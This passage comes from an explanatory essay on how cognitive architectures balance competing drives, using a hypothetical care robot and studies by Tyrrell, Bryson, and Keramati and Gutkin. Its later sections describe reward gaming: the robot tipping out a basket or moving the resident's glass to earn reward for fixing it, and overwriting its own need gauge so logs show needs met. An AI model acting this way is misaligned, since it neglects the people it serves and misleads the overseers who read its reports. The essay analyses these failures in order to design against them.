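|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest urge wins | Serves tidiness (urge 0.8) | Serves attending first (urge 0.5) | A |
| Weighted sum of levels, higher is better | 1.6 | 1.5 | A |
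| Sum of squared shortfalls, lower is better | 1.06 | 0.77 | B |
| Product of levels, higher is better | 0.05 | 0.12 | B |
| Worst-off drive first, higher minimum is better | 0.1 | 0.4 | B |
| Veto on attending below 0.3 | Removed | Allowed | B |

Under the sum, plan A's gain of 0.6 in tidiness outweighs its loss of 0.5 in attending. Squaring the shortfalls changes this because plan A leaves attending 0.9 short, which adds 0.81 to its penalty. Under the product, plan A's attending level of 0.1 cuts the rest of its score to a tenth.

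"Worst-off drive first" can also mean serving whichever drive is lowest now. At the start of the afternoon that is tidiness, so the robot would pick plan A. The rule in the table instead compares the lowest drive level each plan would lead to, so the robot would pick plan B, which has the higher minimum. That rule protects the resident only if the robot can predict how its cleaning will affect her.

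One afternoon of plan A might do little harm. But if the household undoes the work every night and the levels return to where they were, a robot that goes by the sum or the strongest urge will choose plan A again each day, and the resident will go without water every afternoon.

### How much weight it takes to change the choice

In the original example tidiness had a weight of 0.8. With that weight the sum narrowly selects plan B, by 1.42 to 1.40. So whether the resident gets her water depends on a difference of 0.2 in one setting. The other rules tolerate more:

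| Rule | Weight on tidiness above which the robot picks plan A |
|---|---|
| Strongest urge wins | 0.63 |
| Weighted sum | 0.83 |
| Worst-off drive first, using weighted shortfalls | 1.5 |
| Squared shortfalls | 1.8 |
| Weighted product | 1.96 |
| Veto | Never |

With squared shortfalls, plan A's penalty is 1.06 whatever the weight on tidiness, because it has no shortfall there. Plan B's penalty is 0.41 + 0.36 × weight, so plan A wins once the weight exceeds about 1.8. In a weighted product, the weight is an exponent. Plan A scores 0.05 and plan B scores 0.3 × 0.4^weight, so plan A wins once the weight exceeds about 1.96.

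If a designer doubled the weight on tidiness after a complaint about dust, every rule except the veto would therefore fail. The veto only rules out plans, though. It would allow a plan that left attending at 0.31, and the robot would then need another rule to choose among the remaining plans.

### Where the architectures fall

None of the architectures applies one of the six rules in pure form, but each comes close to one or combines several.

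| Architecture | Closest rule | Drive most likely to go unserved |
|---|---|---|
| Soar | Vetoes first, summed values last | One whose operators always rank below others |
| ACT-R | Highest utility wins, with noise | One with a much lower learned utility |
| MicroPsi | Strongest motive wins | One with a low weight or little expected success |
| LIDA | Strongest wins, first for attention and then for action | One that never wins attention |
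| CLARION | Weighted sum, then a random pick | One that few high-scoring goals serve |
| OpenPsi | Combined weight for each rule, then a random pick | One whose rules have little short-term importance |
| Mikeda and Goertzel's design | Products inside a weighted sum | One whose objections count under a single goal |

MicroPsi squares its shortfalls to find the strongest urge, not to compare the results of plans. If two drives have the same weight, the one with the larger shortfall also has the larger square, so squaring doesn't change which one wins. Squaring protects the resident only when the robot compares plans by the sum of the squared shortfalls each would leave. Volkmer and Alsabah's agents came closer to that because they scored each plan by its effects on all their needs.

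CLARION and OpenPsi pick randomly, so every drive has some chance of being served. A drive may still be served too late, as happened with ACT-R's noise.

### When a drive can never win

If the strongest urge wins, a designer can work out in advance whether a drive is at risk of starvation. With the simple formula, a waiting drive's urge can never exceed its weight, and it also has to clear the selection threshold. The drive is therefore sure of service only if

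highest possible urge > lowest urge of the rival in control + selection threshold

This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the waiting drive's urge must also be near its highest at a moment when the rival's is near its lowest.

If every rival drive can reach its target, the rivals' urges can fall to zero, and a drive with almost any weight can take over. A drive that the robot cannot fill, such as certainty, can leave others unserved. Suppose certainty has a weight of 1 and its level never rises above 0.4, so its urge never drops below 0.6. With a threshold of 0.1, another drive needs an urge above 0.7 to take over. If attending to the resident has a weight of 0.7, its urge never exceeds 0.7, even when the resident has had no attention at all, so the robot keeps investigating the house.

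Raising the attending weight to 1 ends the starvation, but the resident still gets poor care. The robot turns to her only when the level falls below 0.3. Once it has raised the level to 0.5, the urge to attend to her is down to 0.5 and certainty takes control again. A log would show regular visits, but the level would move back and forth between 0.3 and 0.5 and never come near an acceptable 0.9.

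Two drives that the robot can satisfy may together keep it from serving a third. If charging and tidying take turns, and neither urge falls below 0.4 before the other takes over, the robot never acts on a third drive with a weight of 0.5.

Squaring the shortfalls helps low-weight drives more than it helps the resident. The urge for certainty then never falls below 0.36, so a drive with a weight above 0.46 can eventually take control. But even a drive with a weight of 1 can't take control until its level falls to about 0.32. Dörner's motivator counts how long a shortfall has lasted and has no maximum, so it removes the ceiling on a neglected drive, but also on the drive that can't be filled.

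### Drives that cast votes

Drives could also share a decision instead of taking turns controlling it. Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel*, a series of blog posts on psychology, describes each drive as a "governor" that casts votes on what to do next. The larger a governor's error, or shortfall, the more votes it gets. A governor can also vote against an action that would increase its error, so the pain governor can oppose touching a hot stove before it hurts.

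The bloggers call the details speculation and don't specify how governors divide their votes, which determines the outcome for the robot. The governor for charge can abstain because both plans leave charge at 0.5. Tidiness then gets 0.8 votes and attending gets 0.5.

- If each drive backs only its favourite plan, plan A wins by 0.8 to 0.5.
- If each drive gives all its votes to every plan that would help it, tidiness supports both plans and plan B wins by 1.3 to 0.8.
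- If each drive has to split its votes equally between the plans it supports, plan B wins by 0.9 to 0.4.

The bloggers think it more likely that governors support many actions at once, which would favour plan B. But they also suggest that votes might depend on how much an action would change each error. In that case, plan A gets 0.8 from tidiness, −0.4 from attending and −0.1 from charge, a total of 0.3, while plan B gets 0.2. This is the weighted sum again, measured from the starting levels, and plan A wins despite attending's votes against it.

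Slime Mold Time Mold adds a gate that counts small votes as zero, so that a slightly hungry animal doesn't leave home for a meal. A designer could use such a gate to let the robot rest. However, a gate of 0.3 would permanently block any drive with a weight of 0.3, even if no other drive competed with it. Some governors may get extra votes, such as the one that keeps a person breathing. Curiosity may keep its votes, because acting on it often makes a person more curious.

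### Tyrrell's simulated animal

In *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, Tyrrell (1993) compared several of these ideas on one task. He simulated a male animal on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, with food, water, predators, hazards, mates and a den. The animal had to eat, drink, keep clean, control its temperature, watch for danger and get home by nightfall, among other things. Its senses were unreliable, and it could live for at most ten simulated days. Its score was the number of times it mated before it died.

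Tyrrell adjusted each mechanism by hand for about the same time, then ran it about 6,600 times across four versions of the world.

| Mechanism | How it chooses | Average matings |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Rosenblatt and Payton | Combines graded preferences from all the drives for each action | 8.31 |
| Drives | Picks the strongest drive, then the best action for it alone | 6.23 |
| Rigid hierarchy | Picks one winner at each level, from drives down to actions | 6.11 |
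| Lorenz | Picks the drive whose reservoir exerts the most pressure | 2.71 |
| Maes | Spreads activation between linked actions | 0.25 |

Tyrrell compares the winning mechanism to a meeting in which every minister sets out the advantages and drawbacks of every option, and the prime minister weighs them all. The alternative is for the prime minister to decide which department has most at stake and adopt its favourite policy. In the simulation, an animal with a hazard to the north and food to the west could go west, which satisfied both drives. If it considered only the hazard, it would run south and miss the food.

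The original version combined preferences by adding them, and the animal scored zero. Looking for food, water, mates or shelter all supported moving, so the animal kept moving and almost never stopped to eat or mate. Similarly, a household robot could collect so many reasons to go to the kitchen, and then to go somewhere else, that it never filled a glass.

Tyrrell found two faults in the plain sum. It counted the same need several times when, for example, food in sight, remembered food and a general search all favored going west. It also counted benefits in full even when the animal would probably never collect them because a predator or a mate was likely to interrupt it first. He added penalties for delay and uncertainty, and replaced the sum with a compromise between the total and the single largest preference. His result therefore supports considering all the drives together, but not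 adding up every reason at full weight.

The Lorenz mechanism failed in a different way. When the animal couldn't find a mate, its reservoir for reproduction kept filling until it outweighed even the need to escape predators, so Tyrrell had to cap the reservoirs. A drive whose strength has no upper limit won't go unserved indefinitely, but after long neglect it can dominate the others. The ethologist David McFarland predicted that low-priority activities such as grooming might never win a contest between drives. This didn't happen in Tyrrell's simulations because he had adjusted the strengths until each drive won about as often as he wanted. Designers who can't observe thousands of simulated lives need another way to find those settings.

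### A strict order of priorities

Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* challenged the idea that an agent has to weigh everything at once. Her animal, built on an architecture called Edmund, checked a list of priorities in order and acted on the first whose conditions held. Escaping predators came first, mating second, and eating and drinking lower down. She tested it in Tyrrell's worlds against his best mechanism, using his code.

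| World | Edmund | Tyrrell's best | Edmund, scarce food | Tyrrell's best, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Variant 1 | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Variant 2 | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Variant 3 | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

Edmund won in three of the four worlds, though its overall lead was not statistically significant until food became scarce. It was also much simpler, with 26 thresholds to set, compared with 264 weights in Tyrrell's mechanism.

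Drives near the bottom of the list were still served because the ones above them were often inactive. Mating ranked above eating, for example, but it took control only when the animal sensed a mate. The same design would be risky for a robot in a house where clutter is nearly always in view. If tidying ranked above attending and was active whenever something was out of place, the robot would seldom reach attending or any drive below it.

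Neither experiment measured balance directly. Bryson first tried an animal that only pursued mates. It lived for less than half a day on average, yet mated slightly more than twice, which beat Tyrrell's best version of Maes's network. An animal that pursues only one drive can score well when only that drive's success counts. For the household robot, a better measure would be how long each need stayed outside its acceptable range.

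### Helping the worst-off drive without ignoring the rest

A designer might have the robot always maximise its lowest need level. Bryson mentions that Humphrys, who evaluated several selection strategies, favoured one that minimises the worst unhappiness among the drives. With a strict minimum, however, a single need that can hardly be improved can make the robot ignore all the others. Suppose certainty is stuck at 0.05. Plans A and B then both have a minimum of 0.05, so the rule can't choose between them. If searching drawers all afternoon would raise certainty to 0.06 and leave every other need at 0.1 or more, the robot would choose that over both plans.

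"Soft maximin" gives the most weight to the worst-off drive but still counts the rest. *Maximin* means making the minimum as large as possible. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), a paper on learning with several objectives, points out that almost any rule of this kind has a smooth version. For the minimum, one option is an average in which low levels count more:

score = sum of [level × exp(−α × level)] ÷ sum of exp(−α × level)

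The setting α controls how heavily the score weights the lowest level. At α = 0 the score is an ordinary average, and plan A beats plan B by 0.53 to 0.50. Plan B wins once α exceeds about 0.26. At α = 10, plan A scores 0.11 and plan B scores 0.44, close to their lowest levels of 0.1 and 0.4.

However, this formula can raise a plan's score when the plan serves a drive less well. At α = 10, reducing plan A's tidiness from 1.0 to 0.5 raises its score from 0.107 to 0.114. The high level had almost no weight in the average, while the medium level has enough to pull the average up slightly. A robot using the formula would have a small incentive to make a tidy room messier.

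Putting each need through a curve before adding avoids that problem. Let x be how far a need is above or below an acceptable level, in units the designer chooses, and let its value be

value = 1 − exp(−x)

A surplus in one need always raises the total score, but never by more than 1. A shortfall of one unit lowers the score by about 1.72, and a shortfall of two lowers it by 6.39. No amount of extra tidiness could therefore make up for leaving the resident one unit short, although large surpluses in two other needs together could.

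That ceiling also makes the robot nearly indifferent to large opportunities. A common alternative keeps the same curve for shortfalls but uses the logarithm of 1 + x for surpluses, which grows slowly without limit. The robot then responds to unusually large gains, but a tidiness surplus of about 4.6 units is enough to offset leaving the resident one unit short. Whichever curve the designer chooses, they have to decide whether anything should be able to offset that shortfall.

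### The case for simple sums

The values from these curves are still added together, as were the squared shortfalls that led to the choice of plan B. The plain sum failed because it gave every 0.1 of a level the same value, however low the level was. A designer can therefore often fix the fault by changing the curve and keeping the addition.

One advantage of addition is that its weights make explicit how much of one need the robot will give up for another, so people can debate and change them. A sum with positive weights also never selects a plan if another is better for one drive and no worse for the rest. The strict minimum can select such a plan. If a plan C matched plan B but left attending at 0.9 instead of 0.6, both would have a minimum of 0.4, so the robot might pick B even though C is better.

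Designers can also guard against choosing the wrong weights. *A New Paradigm for Multicriteria Decision Making*, a notice from the Swiss university EPFL, describes a method Thomas Weber published in 2025 for weighted-sum decisions with unknown weights. The method rates each option by its worst-case ratio. Suppose the robot applies this by dividing each plan's weighted sum by the better plan's sum for the same weights. Plan A does worst when all the weight is on attending, where it achieves 0.1 out of a possible 0.6, or 17%. Plan B does worst when all the weight is on tidiness, where it achieves 40%. The robot picks plan B because its worst case is better, so nobody has to set the weights first.

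A curved sum is probably the best starting point for needs where a shortfall is an inconvenience. It is less suitable where a shortfall causes serious harm, because the other terms in the sum can outweigh the harm if they are large enough.

### What vetoes cost

Under a veto, such as Soar's prohibitions, no benefit can outweigh the harm. One drawback is deadlock. Suppose the designer forbids any plan that leaves charge or attending below 0.3, and both are at 0.35. Fetching water would drain the battery to 0.25, docking first would let attending fall to 0.2, and waiting would eventually push both below the limit. The robot has no permitted plan, although fetching water and then docking is clearly sensible.

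The designer can prepare for conflicts between vetoes by ranking them, or by having the robot choose the smallest violation and call for help. But a veto that gives way whenever it is inconvenient works only as a large weight. It is safer to reserve absolute vetoes for actions the robot can always avoid, such as driving into someone, and to treat levels that fall by themselves as strong needs.

A veto can also make safety the dominant drive. If the rule forbids any plan with a chance of bumping into the resident, the robot will never leave its dock, because every trip carries some risk. The resident will stay thirsty, which is not a violation of the rule. A 1% limit on the estimated risk would let the robot move, but not if its camera were so poor that every estimate came out at 2%.

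Bryson ran into a mild form of this problem. Her animal often sensed predators that weren't there. When she gave avoiding predators too much priority, the false alarms interfered with mating, and when she gave it too little, the animal died sooner. An early version also stayed in shelter so much that it barely explored. After she reduced its desire for shelter, it sometimes wandered so far that it couldn't find its den at night, and she had to add a rule for getting its bearings.

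She found workable settings by trying random combinations of six thresholds in 4,400 runs and retesting the best, which raised the average score by 25%. She also limited how often some precautions could take control. After the animal looked around for predators, that precaution could not take control again for at least five cycles, so the animal could do something else. Similarly, the household robot could check the hallway, then carry the water through before checking again. But its rule against driving into someone would have to stay active the whole time.

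## When should an active drive give way?

After the robot picks plan A or plan B, it must decide how long to stick with it. As with MicroPsi's selection threshold, too little persistence leads to dithering and too much lets one drive dominate.

Persisting with an active drive is worthwhile only because switching takes time. Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015), in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, point out that an animal able to switch instantly between eating and drinking does best by always acting on its stronger motivation. When food and water are far apart, an animal following the same rule wastes time walking between them.

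### Latching

Animals control their behaviour on several time scales. Electrical signals in the brain change within tens of milliseconds, while learned connections between neurons change slowly. Hormones and other chemicals act for minutes or longer, often throughout an episode of feeding or fighting. Bryson (2008) argues in *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection* that higher animals have kept this chemical control, the oldest of the three, because it stops them from dithering between goals. She recommends giving artificial agents a similar lasting state by using a latch.

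A latch has two thresholds and one stored bit. For the robot's battery, it could work like this:

1. When the charge falls below 0.3, the charging drive switches on.
2. It stays on as the charge rises past 0.3.
3. At 0.8 it switches off, and the robot goes back to other work.
4. Between 0.3 and 0.8, the stored bit records whether the drive is on. At 0.5, a robot on its dock keeps charging and a robot clearing the table keeps clearing.

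Without the upper threshold, the robot would leave the dock as soon as the charge passed 0.3 and return almost at once.

Bryson's group found a fault in this design while simulating monkeys. A monkey that had nearly finished grooming when its partner left might spend five minutes chasing another partner, then need only five more seconds of grooming to be satisfied. Bryson's remedy adds a fifth step, in which the agent clears the bit and chooses again if something interrupts the activity.

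In *Flexible latching*, Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010) tested this on five simulated agents that had to eat and drink to survive. The agents could groom one another or explore only when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. Their food and water levels each fell by 0.1 per time step and rose by a net 1.0 per step of eating or drinking. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, and each setting had 15 runs.

Agents with no latch ate and drank for 886 steps and spent the rest of their time going back and forth between food and water, so they never groomed or explored. A latch of 10 units did not help, probably because the longest journey used about 21 units. With a latch of 100 units, the agents explored for 2,037 steps.

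The researchers then forced the agents to leave the food or water they were using. The table shows how many steps the agents spent exploring with a latch of 100.

| Interruptions per activity | Strict latch | Flexible latch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,037 | 2,037 |
| 1 | 1,119 | 1,723 |
| 3 | 57 | 1,458 |
| 5 | 0 | 1,222 |

An agent with a strict latch had to travel to another source and finish its meal there, however little it still needed. Rohlfshagen and Bryson also tried letting agents reconsider only if they were at least a quarter, a half or three-quarters of the way up the latch. None of these restrictions improved on reconsidering at every interruption. The researchers caution that this may not hold when interruptions are more frequent or the latch is smaller.

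In a second world, where food and water ran out and reappeared elsewhere, flexible agents explored for 1,289 steps and strict ones for 689. In both worlds, the interruptions left the agent unable to use its current source. The results therefore support reconsidering when circumstances have changed, but they don't show that a robot should reconsider whenever it hears a noise.

### Drives that inhibit each other

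Drives can also persist by suppressing their rivals, as in the neural circuits that Jiang and Pan describe. In Marshall and colleagues' model, each motivation grows with its own deficit, decays by itself, and falls in proportion to the strength of the other motivation:

change in motivation 1 = a × deficit 1 − decay × motivation 1 − inhibition × motivation 2

The full version adds a term for how fast the deficit is changing. If inhibition is stronger than decay, a small lead grows and the animal stays with one activity longer. Marshall and colleagues varied the travel time and the chance of interruption, each over a tenfold range. The best settings always had inhibition stronger than decay.

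The gain was modest, since the best and worst settings differed by a little over 12% on average. The model also leaves out the main danger of persistence, which is that a neglected need can get worse. It covers a short period in which an unserved deficit stays constant, so neglect only delays relief, whereas the household robot's battery keeps draining while the robot tidies.

A drive can also keep inhibiting others after its own need has been met. *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration* (Guerrero Rosado, Amil and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that had to keep warm and hydrated while the warm part of its arena shrank. Two groups of model neurons, one for each need, inhibited each other. In 50 further runs, the researchers suppressed both groups whenever the agent had satisfied a need, so that the next contest started afresh. The agent then kept its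 temperature and hydration closer to their targets and divided its effort more fairly between the two needs. A household robot could similarly remove the tidying drive's advantage over other drives once the room was tidy.

The two-valley model of Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues has no direct inhibition, because the drives affect each other only through the landscape they share. The average time before random fluctuations push the agent out of its valley is proportional to

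exp(barrier height ÷ noise²)

This makes persistence very sensitive to the noise setting. With both drives at zero, the barrier in their example is 0.0625 high. Reducing the noise from 0.12, the value in one of their simulations, to 0.06 would make the average wait for a switch about 450,000 times longer, so a designer who relied on noise to release the robot from tidying would have very little room for error. If the active drive is at zero, its valley disappears once the rival reaches 0.125, but a stronger active drive raises that threshold.

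### Choosing a goal and pursuing it

These models use the same motivations to start an activity and to continue it. O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) propose in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* that people value things differently at the two stages. While choosing a goal, they weigh the pros and cons carefully. Once they are pursuing it, they mainly value progress towards it and can become almost oblivious to whether it is still worthwhile. For example, people may hesitate for a long time over which task to start, but keep playing solitaire for hours once they have begun.

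O'Reilly later argued that the brain chooses cautiously in the first stage because it is likely to overcommit in the second. Commitment is also practical, because an agent that constantly second-guesses its plans never pursues any of them long enough to find out whether it works.

The danger is that a task may start causing problems after the robot has chosen it. Suppose the robot starts mopping an empty hall, and ten minutes later the resident needs to walk through. O'Reilly and colleagues argue that people reconsider a goal when they persistently fail to make progress, and even then are more likely to change their plan than give up the goal. The resident's arrival doesn't slow the mopping, so a robot that reconsidered only when progress stalled would carry on. It might even record that mopping had inconvenienced her, but use that information only the next time it chose a task.

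O'Reilly and colleagues drew much of their motivation from everyday observation, though they also built a computational model of their proposal. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024) provides experimental evidence of overcommitment. Participants chose repeatedly between continuing with a goal and abandoning it for a better one, and they often persevered too long. Brain scans of 30 people and a study of 26 patients with brain lesions linked this commitment to selective attention. As with MicroPsi's securing rate, a robot whose attention narrowed in this way could miss a rival need, no matter how low its selection threshold was.

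### A robot with two needs

The effect of a threshold is easiest to see with two needs of equal weight. Suppose the robot tidies downstairs and attends to the resident upstairs. Each need falls by 0.02 a minute when unserved and rises by 0.05 a minute when served, up to a maximum of 1. Changing floors takes three minutes, during which both needs fall. Both start at 0.6, and once a minute the robot compares them, using the simple formula for urges. It switches if the other urge is stronger by more than the threshold. Over eight hours, this gives:

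| Threshold | Typical time on each floor | Time each need spends below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 or 2 minutes | About 430 minutes |
| 0.3 | About 13 minutes | 0 |
| 0.8 | About 38 minutes | About 76 minutes |

With no threshold, the robot is always busy and the levels of both needs collapse. Each trip lowers the two levels by a combined 0.12, while a minute of work raises them by only 0.03 overall. The robot therefore has to work for more than four minutes per trip for a net gain. After about an hour, both levels stay below 0.3.

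With a threshold of 0.8, the robot fills one need completely and stays where it is until the other has dropped below 0.2. The neglected need falls further, to 0.12, while the robot travels. Each time a need falls this low, it spends about 13 minutes below 0.3. With a threshold of 1, the robot would never switch.

Any threshold between about 0.15 and 0.6 keeps both needs above 0.3. This wide range holds only if the robot measures both levels correctly and they fall at a steady rate. If the resident falls over, the level of the need to attend to her drops suddenly, and a threshold that worked all morning may keep the robot downstairs.

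### What a safe interruption needs

An urgent need should interrupt the active drive, however strong that drive is. Suppose the robot keeps its threshold of 0.8 but also switches whenever the other need drops below 0.4. It then sets off when that need is at 0.38 and arrives when it is at 0.32, so neither need goes below 0.3. The trigger has to allow for the journey, because if it were set at 0.3, the need would be down to 0.22 when the robot arrived.

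Rohlfshagen and Bryson tried a similar rule in a harsher version of their simulation, where agents could starve. The rule let hunger and thirst interrupt each other at a critical level. With two interruptions per activity, the average time flexible agents spent dead fell from 861 of the 5,000 steps to 417. With three, it fell from 1,143 to 472, but with one, it rose from 0 to 60. The statistical evidence for the improvement was fairly weak.

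An urgency signal that only strengthens a drive gives less protection. *Extended Ramp Goal Module* (Gaudl and Bryson, 2014) gives each behaviour an activation that climbs until the behaviour reaches its goal, then drops. An urgent behaviour multiplies its activation at every step. Agents using this method survived interruptions better than agents with flexible latches. But a drive that the agent has just satisfied starts from a low activation, so it takes longer to gain control when it becomes urgent. If the multiplier is 1.2 and the active drive stays at 40, a rival starting at 10 takes 8 steps to overtake it and a rival starting at 1 takes 21. So a resident who falls just after the robot has visited her would wait longest.

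The check that triggers an interruption also has to run while the robot is busy with another task. LIDA's alarms skip the competition for attention, but they still depend on the robot recognising the event. The robot could listen for the resident at fixed intervals, whatever it was doing.

After an interruption, the robot needs to remember what it was doing. Gaudl and Bryson describe a video-game guard who leaves a burning warehouse door to chase a thief, then goes back to patrolling while the door still burns. The robot also needs a latch, a rule that keeps the interrupting need in control until it reaches 0.6. Without one, two needs that are both below 0.4 can keep interrupting each other, and the robot goes up and down the stairs without helping either. A fall or a fire should still override the latch.

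False alarms use up time that the robot needs for its work. In the two-need example, the robot has to work for at least four minutes in every seven to keep both needs steady, which leaves about 26 minutes an hour for everything else. With a threshold of 0.3, ordinary trips take about 11 of those minutes. If each false alarm causes a six-minute round trip, the robot has time for about two an hour.

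A designer could limit how often an alarm can take control, as Bryson did with her simulated animal's precautions. She also describes a robot that checked its sensors seven times a second but mentioned its low battery only about once every two minutes. She found such schedules hard to set for anything more complicated than a single action. They are also unsafe for emergencies, since a ten-minute limit could make the home robot ignore a real fall one minute after a false alarm. It would be safer to start with a response that takes only a few seconds. On hearing a thud, the robot could stop tidying and call up to the resident, then go upstairs if she asked for help or didn't answer.

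## Does the balance survive learning and self-modification?

A designer can choose targets, weights and thresholds that keep a robot's drives in balance when it is installed. But a robot that learns will keep finding new ways to earn reward, and some of them upset that balance.

### Rewarding the refill

A robot that earns reward for satisfying its needs can learn to create them. Suppose a need's satisfaction level runs from 0 to 1, and a rise counts fully towards the reward while a fall counts at only 0.4. Letting the level fall by 0.5 reduces the reward by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and restoring it adds 0.5. Each cycle therefore earns a net 0.3 and returns the need to its starting level.

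The robot could satisfy its tidiness drive by tipping out the wastepaper basket and picking everything up again, and its attending drive by moving the resident's glass out of reach and then bringing it back to her. It could learn to do this without planning it. If it knocks over the basket by accident and earns a reward for clearing up, ACT-R's utility update and similar learning rules can credit some of that reward to the action that knocked the basket over.

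Designers can create this imbalance without noticing. In Soar, a designer might reward clearing the table but set no penalty for cluttering it, so losses count for nothing. In MicroPsi, where gain and loss set how far events move a need's level, a designer might choose a low loss to make the robot calm. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.4, a cycle of cluttering and tidying that started at 0.5 would take the level down to 0.3 and then up to 0.8. The robot could satisfy its tidiness need this way without making the room any tidier than before.

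### Reward as a reduction in distance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward so that a fall and an equal rise cancel out. They treat the levels of all the needs as a point in space, and measure its distance D from the targets:

D = (sum over needs of |target − level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The settings m and n control how steeply the distance grows as shortfalls get larger. As with the satiation reward in Metoyer's experiment, an action earns the fall in that distance:

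reward = D before the action − D after it

With a single need and both settings at 1, D is the shortfall. Draining half the tank gives a reward of −0.5, and refilling it gives +0.5. If the robot discounts later reward by a factor of 0.9 per step, the refill is worth 0.45 when it considers draining the tank, so the full cycle has a value of −0.05.

Discounting would not have fixed the original scheme, where the cycle would still gain 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25. When the refill comes one step after the loss, the cycle yields a net gain whenever the weight on losses is less than the discount factor.

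Keramati and Gutkin prove a more general result. If γ is the discount factor, D₀ is the starting distance and D₁, D₂ and so on are the distances after each step, then

total reward = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

= D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change where it started, so it can collect more reward only by reducing the discounted sum of its distances from the target. The proof covers any path that ends at the target.

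If γ is exactly 1, the second term vanishes and the total depends only on where the agent starts and finishes. They compare this to a walk between two fixed points on a hill, where a later descent cancels every climb. A robot that didn't discount would be indifferent between keeping the resident comfortable all afternoon and leaving her thirsty until the last minute. With γ just below 1, the robot prefers to keep her comfortable, but only weakly. At 0.999, draining and refilling half the tank lowers the total by only 0.0005.

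Researchers still use this definition of reward. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) applies it to agents that can observe their own internal state and, in one condition, a partner's.

### Conditions on the result

The proof concerns the total distance, so it does not guarantee that every need stays in range. Keramati and Gutkin set n above m, and both above 1, partly to reproduce how a strong need suppresses an animal's interest in its other needs. With n at 4 and m at 2, cutting the resident's shortfall from 0.5 to 0.4 gives the robot a reward of 0.09 if every other need is on target. If the robot also has a shortfall of 0.8 in certainty, the reward for the same help is only 0.027. A need that the robot can never fill therefore reduces its reward for serving the others.

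The agent must also estimate the effects of its actions without bias. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that gave them water by mouth, but not one that delivered it straight to the stomach. They suggest this is because animals judge a drink's value from its taste, before it has reduced their thirst. A household robot that credited itself as soon as it handed over a glass would be making the same kind of estimate, and would earn the reward even if the resident couldn't hold the glass. Bias can also bring back the drain-and-refill problem. If the robot notices everything it picks up but only 40% of what it knocks down, the cycle of knocking things down and picking them up earns +0.3 again.

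*Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) points out that the agent's internal variables, which track its needs, have to be part of the state it learns over. Otherwise the robot learns one average value for fetching water, whether or not the resident is thirsty.

Keramati and Gutkin assume fixed targets and leave out rewards that aren't tied to a regulated quantity, such as rewards for novelty or company. Their simulation of very tasty food, which earns a bonus T however full the agent is, shows what can happen when a designer adds such a reward. The agent settles above its target. When D is the squared shortfall, the bonus has the same effect as raising the target by T ÷ (2K), where K is how much each portion raises the level. If each object the robot puts away raises tidiness by 0.1 and earns a bonus of 0.02, the robot behaves as if its target were 0.1 higher. In the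 half-tank example, draining the tank on purpose would bring a net gain in reward if the bonus were above about 0.056 per refill.

Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*, trained a simulated robot with one need, energy, and four charging stations. The reward depended on how close the energy level was to its target at each step, which also removes the incentive to drain energy and refill it. When all the stations charged equally fast, a robot that used little energy stayed on target in most tests. They then gave each station a fixed "pleasure" bonus. The robot spent most of its time at the station with the largest bonus, and its energy was below target in most tests. A robot that used energy thirty times as fast ignored the bonuses because it had to charge to survive. So the bonus did the most harm where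 the need was easy to meet, as the needs for tidiness and attending usually are on a quiet afternoon.

A learning agent also has to discover which actions are harmful. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent started 30 units from its target and could move one unit at a time in either direction. In a million trials it never strayed more than 40 units away, because it learned from small losses to turn back before large ones. The household robot has no small losses to learn from at the stairs, because one wrong move does all the damage.

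### Changing the gauge

Everything so far assumes that the robot raises a level by changing the world, but it might instead change the stored number. An urge depends on a level, a target and a weight, so a robot that can edit these stored values could remove the urge to tidy by recording the level as 1, lowering the target to the current level, or setting the weight to zero.

Animals can do something similar when an experimenter gives them the means. *About the Neuronal Mechanism of Lateral Hypothalamic Self-Stimulation Response* (Murik, 2011) discusses animals that electrically stimulate a part of their own brain often called the "hunger center". The stimulation seems pleasant although it supplies no food, and Murik notes that researchers do not fully understand why.

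Reward based on distance does not prevent this, and discounting makes the problem worse. Suppose tidiness is at 0.2 and the robot can raise it by 0.01 a minute. If reward counts for 1% less with each minute of delay, 80 minutes of tidying earns a discounted reward of about 0.55. Writing a 1 into the gauge earns 0.8, because the reward all arrives at once. The robot then has no urge to tidy, and its log shows the need as fully met.

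The best protection is to have a separate process write the level and let the rest of the agent only read it. MicroPsi comes closest. A diagram by Bach (2015) shows an urge sensor alongside the agent's sensor for percepts, and lists the body's parameters separately from memory and behaviour scripts. If the code keeps them separate, the robot can change its recorded charge only by charging or running down its battery. ACT-RΦ has the same advantage for thirst, because a separate program simulates the body.

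A read-only gauge doesn't stop the robot from fooling its own camera. A second measurement that the robot can't influence as easily would help, such as a fixed camera in the room or the resident's answer when someone asks whether she has had enough to drink.

### What learning can change

| Architecture | What learning changes | Weights and targets | Where the gauge is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soar | Numeric values and new rules | None built in; rules can overwrite any that a designer adds | Working memory, which rules can write to |
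| ACT-R | Utilities of productions | None built in | None built in, except for the simulated body in ACT-RΦ |
| MicroPsi | Links between needs and the situations that satisfy them | Set by the designer | Body parameters |
| LIDA | What the agent recognises, attends to and does | None built in; the strength of feelings does their job | Perception |
| CLARION | Neural networks, rules and acquired drives | The supervisor can change the gains | The drive subsystem, whose input the supervisor can filter |
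| OpenPsi | Rules and other knowledge in the AtomSpace | Stored with the goals | The AtomSpace, which other programs share |

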